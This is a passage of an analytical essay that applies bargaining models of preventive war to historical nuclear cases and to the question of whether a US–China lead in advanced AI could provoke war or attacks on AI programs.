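In the running example, a slow shift can lead to war. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in two steps of 0.2 instead of one step of 0.4, neither step meets the inefficiency condition, because the power shift is 2.64 in the first round and 2.48 in the second, while the surplus is 4. But B can foresee that from the third round on A will be able to secure 14.4, which is worth about 13.0 today. That leaves B at most 7.0 if the peace lasts, even if A gives it the whole stake in both of the first two rounds. B does better by fighting, which is worth 8.0.

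The same is true if the rise takes three steps, when B can get at most about 7.65 by keeping the peace. With four steps B can get at most 8.27, and peace becomes possible because B has the whole stake for long enough to make up for what comes afterwards.

Patience strongly affects how slow a shift can be and still cause war. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.95, the peace would break down even if the rise were spread over 18 rounds, at little more than 0.02 a round. If a round is a year, the conditions for such a war are demanding. Governments would have to forecast the balance of power almost two decades ahead, agree on the forecast, and care nearly as much about the end of that period as about the present. A government that worries mainly about the next few years would be much less likely to fight over a slow decline.

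An expected shift in power might not lead to war until just before the shift. Suppose both states know that A's chance of winning will jump from 0.5 to 0.9 between the fifth round and the sixth. B has no reason to attack in the first round, because it would have the same chance of winning in the fifth and would avoid four rounds of damage by waiting. So if the shift is still to come, a long period of peace is weak evidence that the states have solved their commitment problem.

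### How such wars end

In Powell's model, a war ends when one state eliminates the other, but most real wars end without a total military victory. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 67 such wars among the 104 fought between states from 1816 to 1991, and they argue that the theory is incomplete if it cannot explain them. Suppose A and B make peace while A is still about to grow stronger. A's promises are then no more believable than they were before the war. If the two can settle anyway, it is hard to argue that A's unreliable promises caused the war.

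They answer that fighting can shrink the power shift itself. In their model, a war is a series of battles, and the two sides can stop and bargain between battles. The shift arises because a state that lays down its arms could lose everything it has left to a surprise attack. Each battle uses up resources, so the attacker would gain less as the war goes on. Eventually the gain is too small to be worth the risk of more fighting.

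Suppose each battle has a one-in-five chance of ending in one side's collapse. In this model, war is certain as long as the two sides together have enough resources, counting the prize, for 26 more battles. With enough for only 25, peace becomes possible if they are about equally able to continue. Two states that start with enough for 30 will therefore fight at least five battles, unless one collapses first, and may then make peace even though neither has learned anything new about the other.

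That peace depends on a threat to fight to the end if the other side cheats. Leventoğlu and Slantchev doubt that such a threat is believable, since both sides would rather negotiate again than carry it out. When their model excludes such threats, the war can end only at certain moments, and both states may end up worse off than if they had conceded the whole prize at the start.

This explains how exhaustion can end a war over the advantage of surprise. It fits less well when A is growing stronger for reasons unrelated to the war, because A might keep growing after both sides were exhausted. *Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power* (Powell 2012) explains this case better. In its model of a state consolidating its power, the factions fight when power is shifting rapidly, partly to hold off the shift. A war of this kind could end in a settlement once B had destroyed whatever was making A stronger.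 B could then believe A's promises again, at least until A began to rebuild.

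## Evidence that shifting power causes conflict

The quantities in Fearon's and Powell's models are hard to measure in real disputes, but in a laboratory an experimenter can set them and tell everyone what they are. Several researchers have done this with students and small sums of money. Others have looked for a link between shifting power and conflict in real wars, where they have to estimate the quantities.

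### A longer future, more fighting

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had pairs of students play Fearon's version of the game. In each period, A offered B a share of a resource worth 1. If B refused, a computer drew a winner, who kept the whole resource for the rest of the game, and each player lost 0.2. A's chance of winning the draw was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 from the second on. Both players knew all of this.

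The experiment varied how long the game was likely to last. After each period, the game had a 30 percent chance of continuing for one group of 36 students (the short game) and a 70 percent chance for another 36 (the long game). In the short game, B can expect 0.8 by fighting at once and up to 1.07 by waiting, so the theory predicts peace. In the long game, B can expect 2.13 by fighting at once and up to 1.56 by waiting, so the theory predicts that B will refuse any first offer.

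Each student played eleven others, then played them all again. The first time through, the length of the game made no clear difference to how often B refused. The second time, B refused 63 percent of first offers in the long game and 51 percent in the short one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 percent of the time, so this is fairly weak evidence. But many offers in the short game were too low. They averaged 0.63, while in theory B should hold out for 0.73. Among offers of 0.7 or more, B refused 61 percent in the long game and only 35 percent in the short one, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

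A longer future made the students fight more, as Fearon's model predicts, whereas in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it tends to make people more cooperative. But fighting reduced the pair's total payoff by 0.4 in both games, which was 28 percent of what an average short game would yield and only 12 percent of what a long one would. Some of the extra fighting may have happened because the loss was smaller relative to the prize. And since A grew stronger in both games, the experiment does not show how much the students would have fought if power had stayed the same.

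### Promises in the laboratory

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, came closer to testing the broken promise itself. Their game has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight ends the game and cancels any earlier offer. Each player then loses 5 tokens, and a lottery decides who gets all 20 tokens. In the main version, the declining player has an 80 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first stage and 30 percent in the second.

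Fighting immediately is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player, but the rising player can offer only 10 in the first stage. The rising player can also promise a generous offer in the second stage, but the promise isn't binding, and by then the rising player has no reason to keep it. The researchers tested this version and six variations on it with 470 students in Nanjing, each of whom played 20 rounds.

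| Version | Declining player expects from fighting at once | Theory predicts | Rounds with a fight in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 11 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift (70% chance in the first stage) | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding second offer | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of chat before each round | 11 | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner in every round | 11 | War | 37.4% |
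| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | 15 | War | 71.8% |

The smaller shift in power reduced fighting by about 16 percentage points, but the size of the shift may not explain the whole effect. The researchers made the shift smaller by weakening the declining player in the first stage, which also made immediate fighting less attractive regardless of what happened later. Making the offer binding reduced fighting by about 12 percentage points. This is a better test of commitment because it changes only whether the promise is binding and leaves the value of fighting the same.

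The reduction would probably have been larger if the rising players had promised more. In 42 percent of cases, they committed to less than the 11 tokens that the declining player could expect from fighting. Declining players fought after 60 percent of these offers, and after 32 percent of offers that totaled 11 tokens or more.

In the main version, the non-binding announcements had no measurable effect on whether declining players fought. Declining players were right to ignore them, because rising players who reached the second stage offered less than half a token on average.

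Even so, the declining players kept the peace in more than 40 percent of first stages in the main version, where the theory predicts they never would. Caution may explain much of this. Fighting was worth only one token more on average than accepting an offer of 10, and it meant risking a loss of 5 for a chance to gain 15. When fighting cost 1 token and the gamble was much better, they fought in nearly three-quarters of rounds. Fairness also mattered. When fighting cost 9 tokens, a first offer of 7 should have been enough, but declining players tended to hold out for 10, half of the total. Once rising players had learned to offer that much, fighting almost disappeared.

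Letting players chat reduced fighting by about half, although the theory gives no reason to expect this. Some pairs settled on 5 tokens in each stage, which required the declining player to trust the rising one. Declining players refused a first offer of 5 about 31 percent of the time when they could chat and 66 percent when they could not. We may not be able to infer much about governments from trust between students playing for a few dollars.

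Playing the same partner throughout also helped, because the rising player became weak again at the start of every round and had to face a partner who remembered the last one. This finding is a poor guide to a lasting change in power, since a state that has overtaken its rival for good does not become weak again.

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015), unlike the two experiments above, compares commitment problems with private information. It found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. This is the most direct experimental support for the idea that fully informed parties will still fight, though failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none.

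In all three experiments, the declining player can counter the shift only by fighting. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, describe a planned experiment that adds another option. Trade will increase the amount the two players share but speed up one player's rise, which the other will be able to slow with sanctions.

### What governments expected

Some well-known claims about preventive war may overstate how often shifting power causes conflict. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started out as a preventive war". Abbink and colleagues report that Graham Allison found 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. But rivalries that ended in war are easier to remember than those that faded away, and a war between a rising and a declining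 state can start for other reasons. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) also calls large and rapid shifts caused by economic change "exceedingly rare", so they are unlikely to explain most wars.

A statistical test needs a measure of what governments expected, but data on past power record only what happened. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson used a statistical model to predict states' future power, and from this estimated each state's future chance of winning a war against another. When one state's estimated future chance rose, the other became more likely to start a war, as the theory predicts. But these forecasts are the researchers' rather than the governments', and a single forecast for each pair of states cannot capture a disagreement like the one between Russia and Japan over their relative strength in 1904.

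Nuclear weapons programs may be a better test, because a finished bomb would change the balance of power suddenly and rivals can often see it coming. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared countries and found that unfinished weapons programs were associated with the onset of militarized conflict. They argue that rivals have a reason to settle their grievances by force before the program succeeds. The association could also arise because states that expect a war have more reason to seek a bomb.

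Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They measured how threatening the program would have looked, for instance by whether the two states had a history of violent conflict, but not how far a bomb would have shifted the balance of power. Their estimate for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and Fox and colleagues got the same result from the original data in 2020. An estimate nearly three times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not directly measure how much more likely an attack becomes.

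This gives the bargaining theory some support. A state loses from another's growing power only if the two have something to dispute, and a history of war suggests that they do. But a state that simply feared a nuclear attack would also worry most about the countries it had fought before.

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a later survey of the cases, Fuhrmann argues that the type of government running a nuclear program also matters. All the strikes on states without nuclear weapons hit non-democracies, although several democracies considered building a bomb or built one. Fuhrmann argues that legislatures and courts hold democratic leaders to international norms, which would make their promises more credible. But American officials also complained that Saddam Hussein was "mercurial" and that Iran's government was not transparent. These complaints were partly about not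 knowing what a rival would do, so the pattern supports both a commitment explanation and an informational one.

The evidence is also mixed on whether the prospect of retaliation or condemnation deters states from attacking nuclear programs. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that it does not, but Fuhrmann's survey describes several governments that held back for those reasons. The statistical data include plans that governments never carried out, so it may be hard to see in them when these concerns stopped an attack at a late stage.

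### Israel's attack on Osirak

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear research reactor near Baghdad. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes, and it was under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs and that "another Holocaust would have happened".

Begin feared that Iraq would use the bomb, whereas the declining state in Fearon's model expects to live in peace on worse terms. There was still a commitment problem, because Iraq could not have bound itself never to use a bomb once it had one. But Iraq's intentions were also quite uncertain. Many policymakers condemned the raid because they thought the safeguards should have made it difficult to use the reactor for weapons. Israel might have left Osirak alone if it had been sure that they were right.

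The expected shift in power gave Israel a motive to attack, but the good chance of success and the low risk to Israel better explain why it did. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq's program depended on one main facility, so Israel needed to destroy only one target. Iraq was also busy fighting Iran, whose aircraft had already bombed the reactor and done little damage. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Algeria may have wanted a bomb too, but Israel did not attack its nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

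Osirak therefore resembles the limited raid discussed earlier more than the all-out war in Powell's model. Such a raid may only delay the shift in power. Ten years later, during the Gulf War, the United States bombed numerous Iraqi nuclear facilities but missed others because it did not know they existed or where they were.

### American restraint, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. American leaders knew that the monopoly would end and that the Soviet Union would then be much harder to coerce, but they did not attack.

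If a large expected shift in power were enough to cause a war, the United States would have attacked the Soviet Union before the Soviets had nuclear weapons. The likely losses in such a war are a better explanation of its restraint. One raid could not have ended the Soviet program, so the United States would probably have had to fight the Soviet Union itself. Victory was doubtful, because the United States had few atomic bombs in the early years and had sent most of its wartime army home, while Soviet troops in Germany could have moved west. Many Americans would also have thought an unprovoked attack wrong, which the simple models leave out.

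American estimates generally put the first Soviet bomb some years later than 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. The United States therefore still seemed to have time to wait in 1946 and 1947, so the peace of those years is weak evidence that it had ruled out a preventive war. The Americans learned how close the Soviet Union was only after it had tested a bomb. Studies of war usually treat hidden information as a cause of conflict, but here it may have helped to keep the peace. Some Americans still called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, and President Eisenhower raised the question in a 1953 letter.

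One can make Powell's condition fit this case only by choosing a value for the cost of the war afterwards. Nobody measured that cost at the time, so the case is a weak test of the theory.

Officials' reasons are clearer in some later cases. In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered stopping China from getting the bomb. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The United States held back partly because officials thought the military toll would be too high, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In the 1980s Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. India never attacked the plant, partly because officials feared international condemnation.

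Researchers know about these cases because the governments got as far as making plans. A government that considered an attack and rejected it in a single meeting may have left no record, and one that never considered attacking left none. Lists of attacks and near-attacks therefore probably exaggerate how often a rival's rise endangers peace.

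## How large and how sudden a power shift from AI could be

People can only argue about how much advanced AI would shift the balance of power, because nobody has seen it happen. Governments that considered attacking a nuclear program after 1945, by contrast, knew what a finished bomb could do. In Powell's model, if war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, patient states go to war when one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. To cause war in this way, AI would have to produce a rise of about that size faster than the two sides could adjust their bargains.

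### Routes to a decisive advantage

A small lead in AI could become a large one if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. The first country to reach that point would build better systems faster, and those systems would speed up its research further, in a feedback loop usually called an intelligence explosion. Delaney stresses in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the gap in capability matters more than the date a country reaches superintelligence. If Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, the United States would gain little by reaching superintelligence a week earlier. If the gap were wide, the United States could interfere with China's AI projects and build up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

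Part of that advantage might come from new weapons. Rendall and colleagues collect warnings that AI could help a state invent biological weapons, find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. The last two matter most here because they could take away a rival's best protection, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

AI could also shift power more slowly, through economic growth. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A country that kept the resulting growth to itself could soon outspend every other country on arms. But CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) cautions that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power.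 The system would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not.

### Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence

Fearon, however, argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025) that AGI would not let a country take much territory from a nuclear-armed state. Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so the argument does not depend on how capable AI becomes or how soon.

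Fearon's argument starts from a point that Thomas Schelling made in the 1960s. Nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it is fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons despite having thousands more warheads. If the existing American advantage in wealth and arms achieves so little, Fearon sees no reason why growth from AGI would achieve much more.

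Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is.

To escape this, a country would need to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in one strike or stop nearly every weapon the rival launched. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right. If there were 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, the whole strike would succeed about 37 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent per step, it would succeed about 90 percent of the time.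 The attacker would need to know which figure was right, but it could not find out by rehearsing the strike. Simulations could help, but Fearon points out that nobody could tell whether their forecasts were accurate or badly misleading. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon draws on, goes further and argues that no computer could solve the problem of combining all the sensor data.

A cyberattack on the rival's command system might avoid some of these steps, but the damage would probably be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

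The defender can also make the attacker's task harder, even without AGI. It can add decoys, better isolate its command systems from outside networks, and send orders using printed tables of random codes. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia in Lake Baikal. To get past missile defense, a state can use missiles that change course at random, or do without missiles. Russia is developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defense. A state could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory in advance. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against Russian airfields, and traffickers smuggle huge quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them.

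Fearon accepts that one can always imagine an AGI that defeats any given countermeasure, for example by controlling the minds of the other country's leaders. But no policy can be shown to work if we consider every capability that physics allows, and nuclear weapons would not be the main worry in a world with reliable mind control.

The chapter treats power shifts as more plausible in conventional war. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A side that could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling the enemy's networks might gain a large temporary advantage. Fearon guesses that once both sides had AGI, defenders would benefit more, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing ground.

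Fearon also concedes that AGI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, or reduce the damage from retaliation. Fearon thinks a deliberate attack would still be unlikely, but the threatened state would take countermeasures, leading to an arms race. That race could be dangerous and expensive even if neither country ever gained an advantage it could use.

### Replies from those who expect more

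Rendall and colleagues are not reassured by Fearon's doubts about defining superintelligence. They object that a threat can be real even if people find it hard to picture. Humans who ask whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

The comparison rightly suggests that Fearon's list of obstacles may leave out what a superintelligence would do. It does not show that a disarming strike is likely, though, and leaders would still have to risk their cities on a plan that they could not test and might not understand. They might do so if the system had been right about everything else they could check, but that would take an unusual degree of trust.

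Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, also expects much more of superintelligence than Fearon does. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Overthrowing a government differs from disarming a foreign nuclear power, but a system that could do the first might be very good at manipulating people. Fearon allows that highly effective mind control could undo nuclear deterrence.

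Delaney takes the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously but largely agrees with Fearon about nuclear weapons. One speculative plan is to send tiny drones to block missile launchers with small explosions. Delaney thinks the drones would probably miss some launchers, which could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Delaney therefore distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost certain to get what it wants, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with almost no harm to itself. The United States might have a decisive advantage and still be unwilling to risk losing several cities.

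Fearon's countermeasures also take time. A state can disconnect a network quickly but needs years to build submarines. Defenders could probably keep up if AI improved slowly, but some might not if it improved fast enough.

### How fast AI is improving

The nonprofit METR measures AI progress by the length of task a system can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The task lengths were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor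 of 2.3 in either direction.

Most of these tasks involve software, and many have answers that a computer can check. AI does less well where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful, although newer models came closer than those of a year before. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style extrapolations with figures from inside AI companies. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times what Google saw.

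Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the scale used to measure it. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. METR's chart shows exponential growth over the same period, though neither the index nor the chart measures military power.

An intelligence explosion would require AI to speed up AI research, and there is some evidence that this has begun. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot properly check these estimates because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

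In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to earlier dates mainly because of that estimate. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4 percent. AI may be moving faster than they expected, but forecasts that change this much after one report are a weak basis for predicting the balance of power.

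Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked two forecasters how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, put the chance at around 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put it above 50 percent. They agreed that their probabilities were not very far apart, and that even the lower one was high enough to require a plan.

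### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI vary with what people measure. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed", since the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. But Shen (2026) reports a British and American test of cyberattack ability in which Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, scored 32.2 percent and top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The gap can evidently be small in general ability but large in a skill that matters for war.

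At METR's doubling rate, a country seven months ahead could automate tasks nearly four times as long as its rival could. That ratio would stay the same if both kept the same pace, but the lead would widen if AI sped up research in the leading country first. Suppose AI began to speed up research in the United States seven months before it did in China, and the United States then progressed 1.7 times as fast as before, which is about what Lifland and colleagues infer for Anthropic today. By the time China reached the same point, the United States would be 12 months ahead, measured at the earlier pace. If AI made research ten times faster, the lead would be almost six years by the same measure.

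Theft could erase much of this advantage. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. Christiano has a similar worry, and wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their secrets. A stolen model would still need chips, and Delaney notes that China has fewer, so China might not keep up even with the same software. The lead in computing power may therefore last longer than the lead in models.

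### From capability to military power

An AI system could improve greatly in a year while the army that owns it hardly changes. Fearon imagines an AGI that has a brilliant design for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories, work out the production process and settle many small questions about both. The military would then have to learn to use the drones, which would take thousands more decisions. The people involved would have different goals and information, and a better design would not change that. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country uses AGI to reform its arms industry, and that whether a country can do this will depend more on its government and society than on its AI.

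A country could also lead in AI but use it less than its rival does. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan described Chinese policy as aiming to use AI throughout the economy, including in manufacturing, rather than to reach AGI. If that policy works, China could gain industrial strength while its best models stay several months behind.

Cyberattacks are the main exception. An attacker can use new software at once and copy it easily, so a lead in capability could become a lead in hacking within days. The Kimi K3 result may therefore be more relevant to a sudden shift than the general indexes are.

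Production delays may not slow the shift enough for peace. In the earlier example of a slow shift, a rise of 0.4 in A's chance of winning still led to war when it took three rounds, and peace became possible only when it took four. If a round is a year, an army that took two years to absorb a new technology would still be changing too quickly for peace by this standard, while one that took ten years would not. The example also leaves out that delays give the weaker state time to copy the technology or build defenses.

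### What each view implies for D

None of these writers gives a figure for D, the rise in A's chance of winning, so the values below are only illustrations. Both states start with an even chance of winning and are very patient, and B keeps everything saved by avoiding war. In the table, unlike in the earlier examples, AI can change how destructive a war would be.

| View of AI | D | Share destroyed by war now | Share destroyed by war later | B gets per round by fighting now | B gets at most by waiting | Result |
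|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence holds (Fearon) | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.78 | Peace possible |
| Modest edge in a conventional war over disputed territory | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.48 | Peace possible |
| Large edge in the same war | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | War |
| Decisive advantage, but B can still retaliate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Peace possible |
| Overwhelming advantage | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | War |

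On Fearon's view, D is close to zero when a nuclear state's survival is at stake, but it could be larger in a dispute over territory that neither side would fight a nuclear war to hold. A conventional lead could then be enough to cause a war, even though nuclear deterrence still protected both capitals.

In the last two rows, A is certain to win after the shift, so D is the same in both, but only the overwhelming advantage leads to war. If B can still destroy some of A's cities, A cannot demand very much. If A can disarm B, A would lose little in a later war and could demand nearly everything. B then prefers to fight now, even though the war would destroy more than half the stake. The earlier result, that wars this destructive cannot meet Powell's condition, assumed that war would be just as destructive after the shift. The table leaves out losses beyond the stake itself, such as millions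 of deaths, which would make B more reluctant to fight.

The forecasters' disagreement affects B's choice because B would have to decide whether to attack based on how likely the power shift is. Suppose both states agree on the chance that A will gain an overwhelming advantage, and agree that the balance of power will stay the same if it doesn't. If a war now would destroy 60 percent of the stake, B does better by waiting unless that chance is above about 86 percent. If the war would destroy only 20 percent, B would attack if the chance were above 40 percent. That threshold lies between Erdil's estimate and Kokotajlo's, but they were estimating the chance of an intelligence explosion, and the chance that one state would gain an overwhelming advantage from it must be lower. B would also attack at a lower chance of a shift if it expected A to take most of what war would have destroyed.

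## Whether states would attack a rival's AI program

A state that fears a rival's progress in AI could stop it without invading. It could bomb the rival's data centers, much as Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, cut off their electricity, or damage the software. Delaney examines a scenario in which the United States is ahead and China attacks, but the same reasoning applies to any two rivals.

The argument starts from the claim that superintelligence may give the country that builds it a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks this is more likely than not if only one country builds it. Other countries could then no longer punish that country for breaking promises it had made to reassure them. A rival that foresees this may prefer to attack before the system is finished. If the country building it could guarantee to share the wealth and leave others alone, the rival would do far better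 to accept that offer than to risk nuclear war.

A rival might reject this reasoning because it doubts that AI will be decisive. It might also expect the United States to gain a decisive advantage but use it with restraint, since a country that can break its promises will not necessarily do so. Even a government that expects the worst has little reason to attack if the attack would probably fail or lead to nuclear war.

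### Four variables

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), from the American policy research organization RAND, presents a framework for judging these risks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four main variables: what kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and how inevitable they think conflict with the rival is.

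AGI could cause a very dangerous shift in power, but only under certain assumptions. Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first country's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind may think it has time to catch up.

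B's loss depends heavily on how long A's lead lasts. Suppose B gets half the stake each year while power is balanced, and a tenth once A has an overwhelming advantage. With a discount factor of 0.95, if B loses 0.4 of the stake every year forever, its total loss is worth 8 times the annual stake today. If the lead lasts only two years, B loses 0.78 times the annual stake, less than a tenth as much. B could therefore tolerate a short American lead, unless it thought the United States would use those two years to make the lead permanent.

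The variable for inevitable conflict covers both war and the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands. Fearon's declining state fights to avoid a peace on such terms. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the Perry World House collection, warns against assuming that relations between Washington and Beijing will stay as hostile as they are. He notes that many people predict dramatic technological change but expect the rivalry to stay the same, even though both countries will have new leaders, probably before AGI arrives. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, however, and if shorter forecasts are right, the present leaders may still be in office when it arrives.

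### Protecting a lead

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely overall, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. If the United States got AGI first, for example, it would be more likely to attack China's program than China would have been to attack the American one beforehand.

Powell's model suggests one reason a state might attack a rival's AI program. In the earlier example of an overwhelming advantage, B can secure 0.20 by fighting now, and A can secure 0.90 by fighting later, when it can disarm B. These add up to 1.10, which is more than the whole stake, so B attacks if it is certain that A will gain the advantage.

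Now suppose A already has the advantage, and both sides are certain that B will catch up and make war as even and destructive as before. A can secure 0.90 by fighting now, and B will be able to secure 0.20 later. The total is again 1.10, so A attacks.

When the future is uncertain, B still attacks only if it thinks A has more than about an 86 percent chance of gaining the advantage, while A attacks if it thinks B has more than a 50 percent chance of catching up. A's threshold is lower because its war would destroy only 10 percent of the stake, compared with 60 percent for B's. A rival that is only months behind, and may be able to steal the leading model, could easily have a better than even chance of catching up.

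This explanation depends on A being able to disarm B. If B could still retaliate and destroy 60 percent of the stake, A would get only 0.40 by fighting and could get 0.80 or more by waiting, so it would not attack. Fearon expects nuclear-armed states to keep the ability to retaliate. If he is right, there may be little danger of either kind of attack between the United States and China, at least in the form of open war.

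### Would an attack work?

Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power plants, AI models, researchers and investors as possible targets. An attacker could use missiles, cyberattacks, assassination or sabotage so subtle that the victim may not notice it. But stopping a whole national program might require hitting a great many of these targets.

Michael Mazarr, another RAND analyst, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Cyberattacks would be less provocative, but Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether they would be enough.

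Recent strikes show that data centers are vulnerable and that states at war will attack them, but they provide little evidence about whether a government would start a war to slow a rival's AI program. The Intercept (2026) reports that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. These were the first deliberate attacks on private data centers, and they damaged buildings and disrupted power. On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a state-run bank's data center in Tehran, according to Georgia Tech. Iran struck the Amazon sites, which were outside the United States, to retaliate in a war that had already begun, not to slow American AI.

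Even a successful attack might only delay the rival's program. In the example above, stopping A's program forever is worth 8 to B, but delaying it for two years is worth 0.78. A delay is worth more if B can use it to catch up. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. But a country that cannot compete would gain little from a delay and might have to keep attacking.

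China also has a reason not to attack, since it could destroy research that it might otherwise steal. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. Chinese leaders may even doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. A government that thinks this way would rather spy on American laboratories than attack them.

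### The risk of nuclear war

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Training an AI model kills nobody, and a government would have to explain to its own people why it was risking their lives to prevent it. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take that risk again if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

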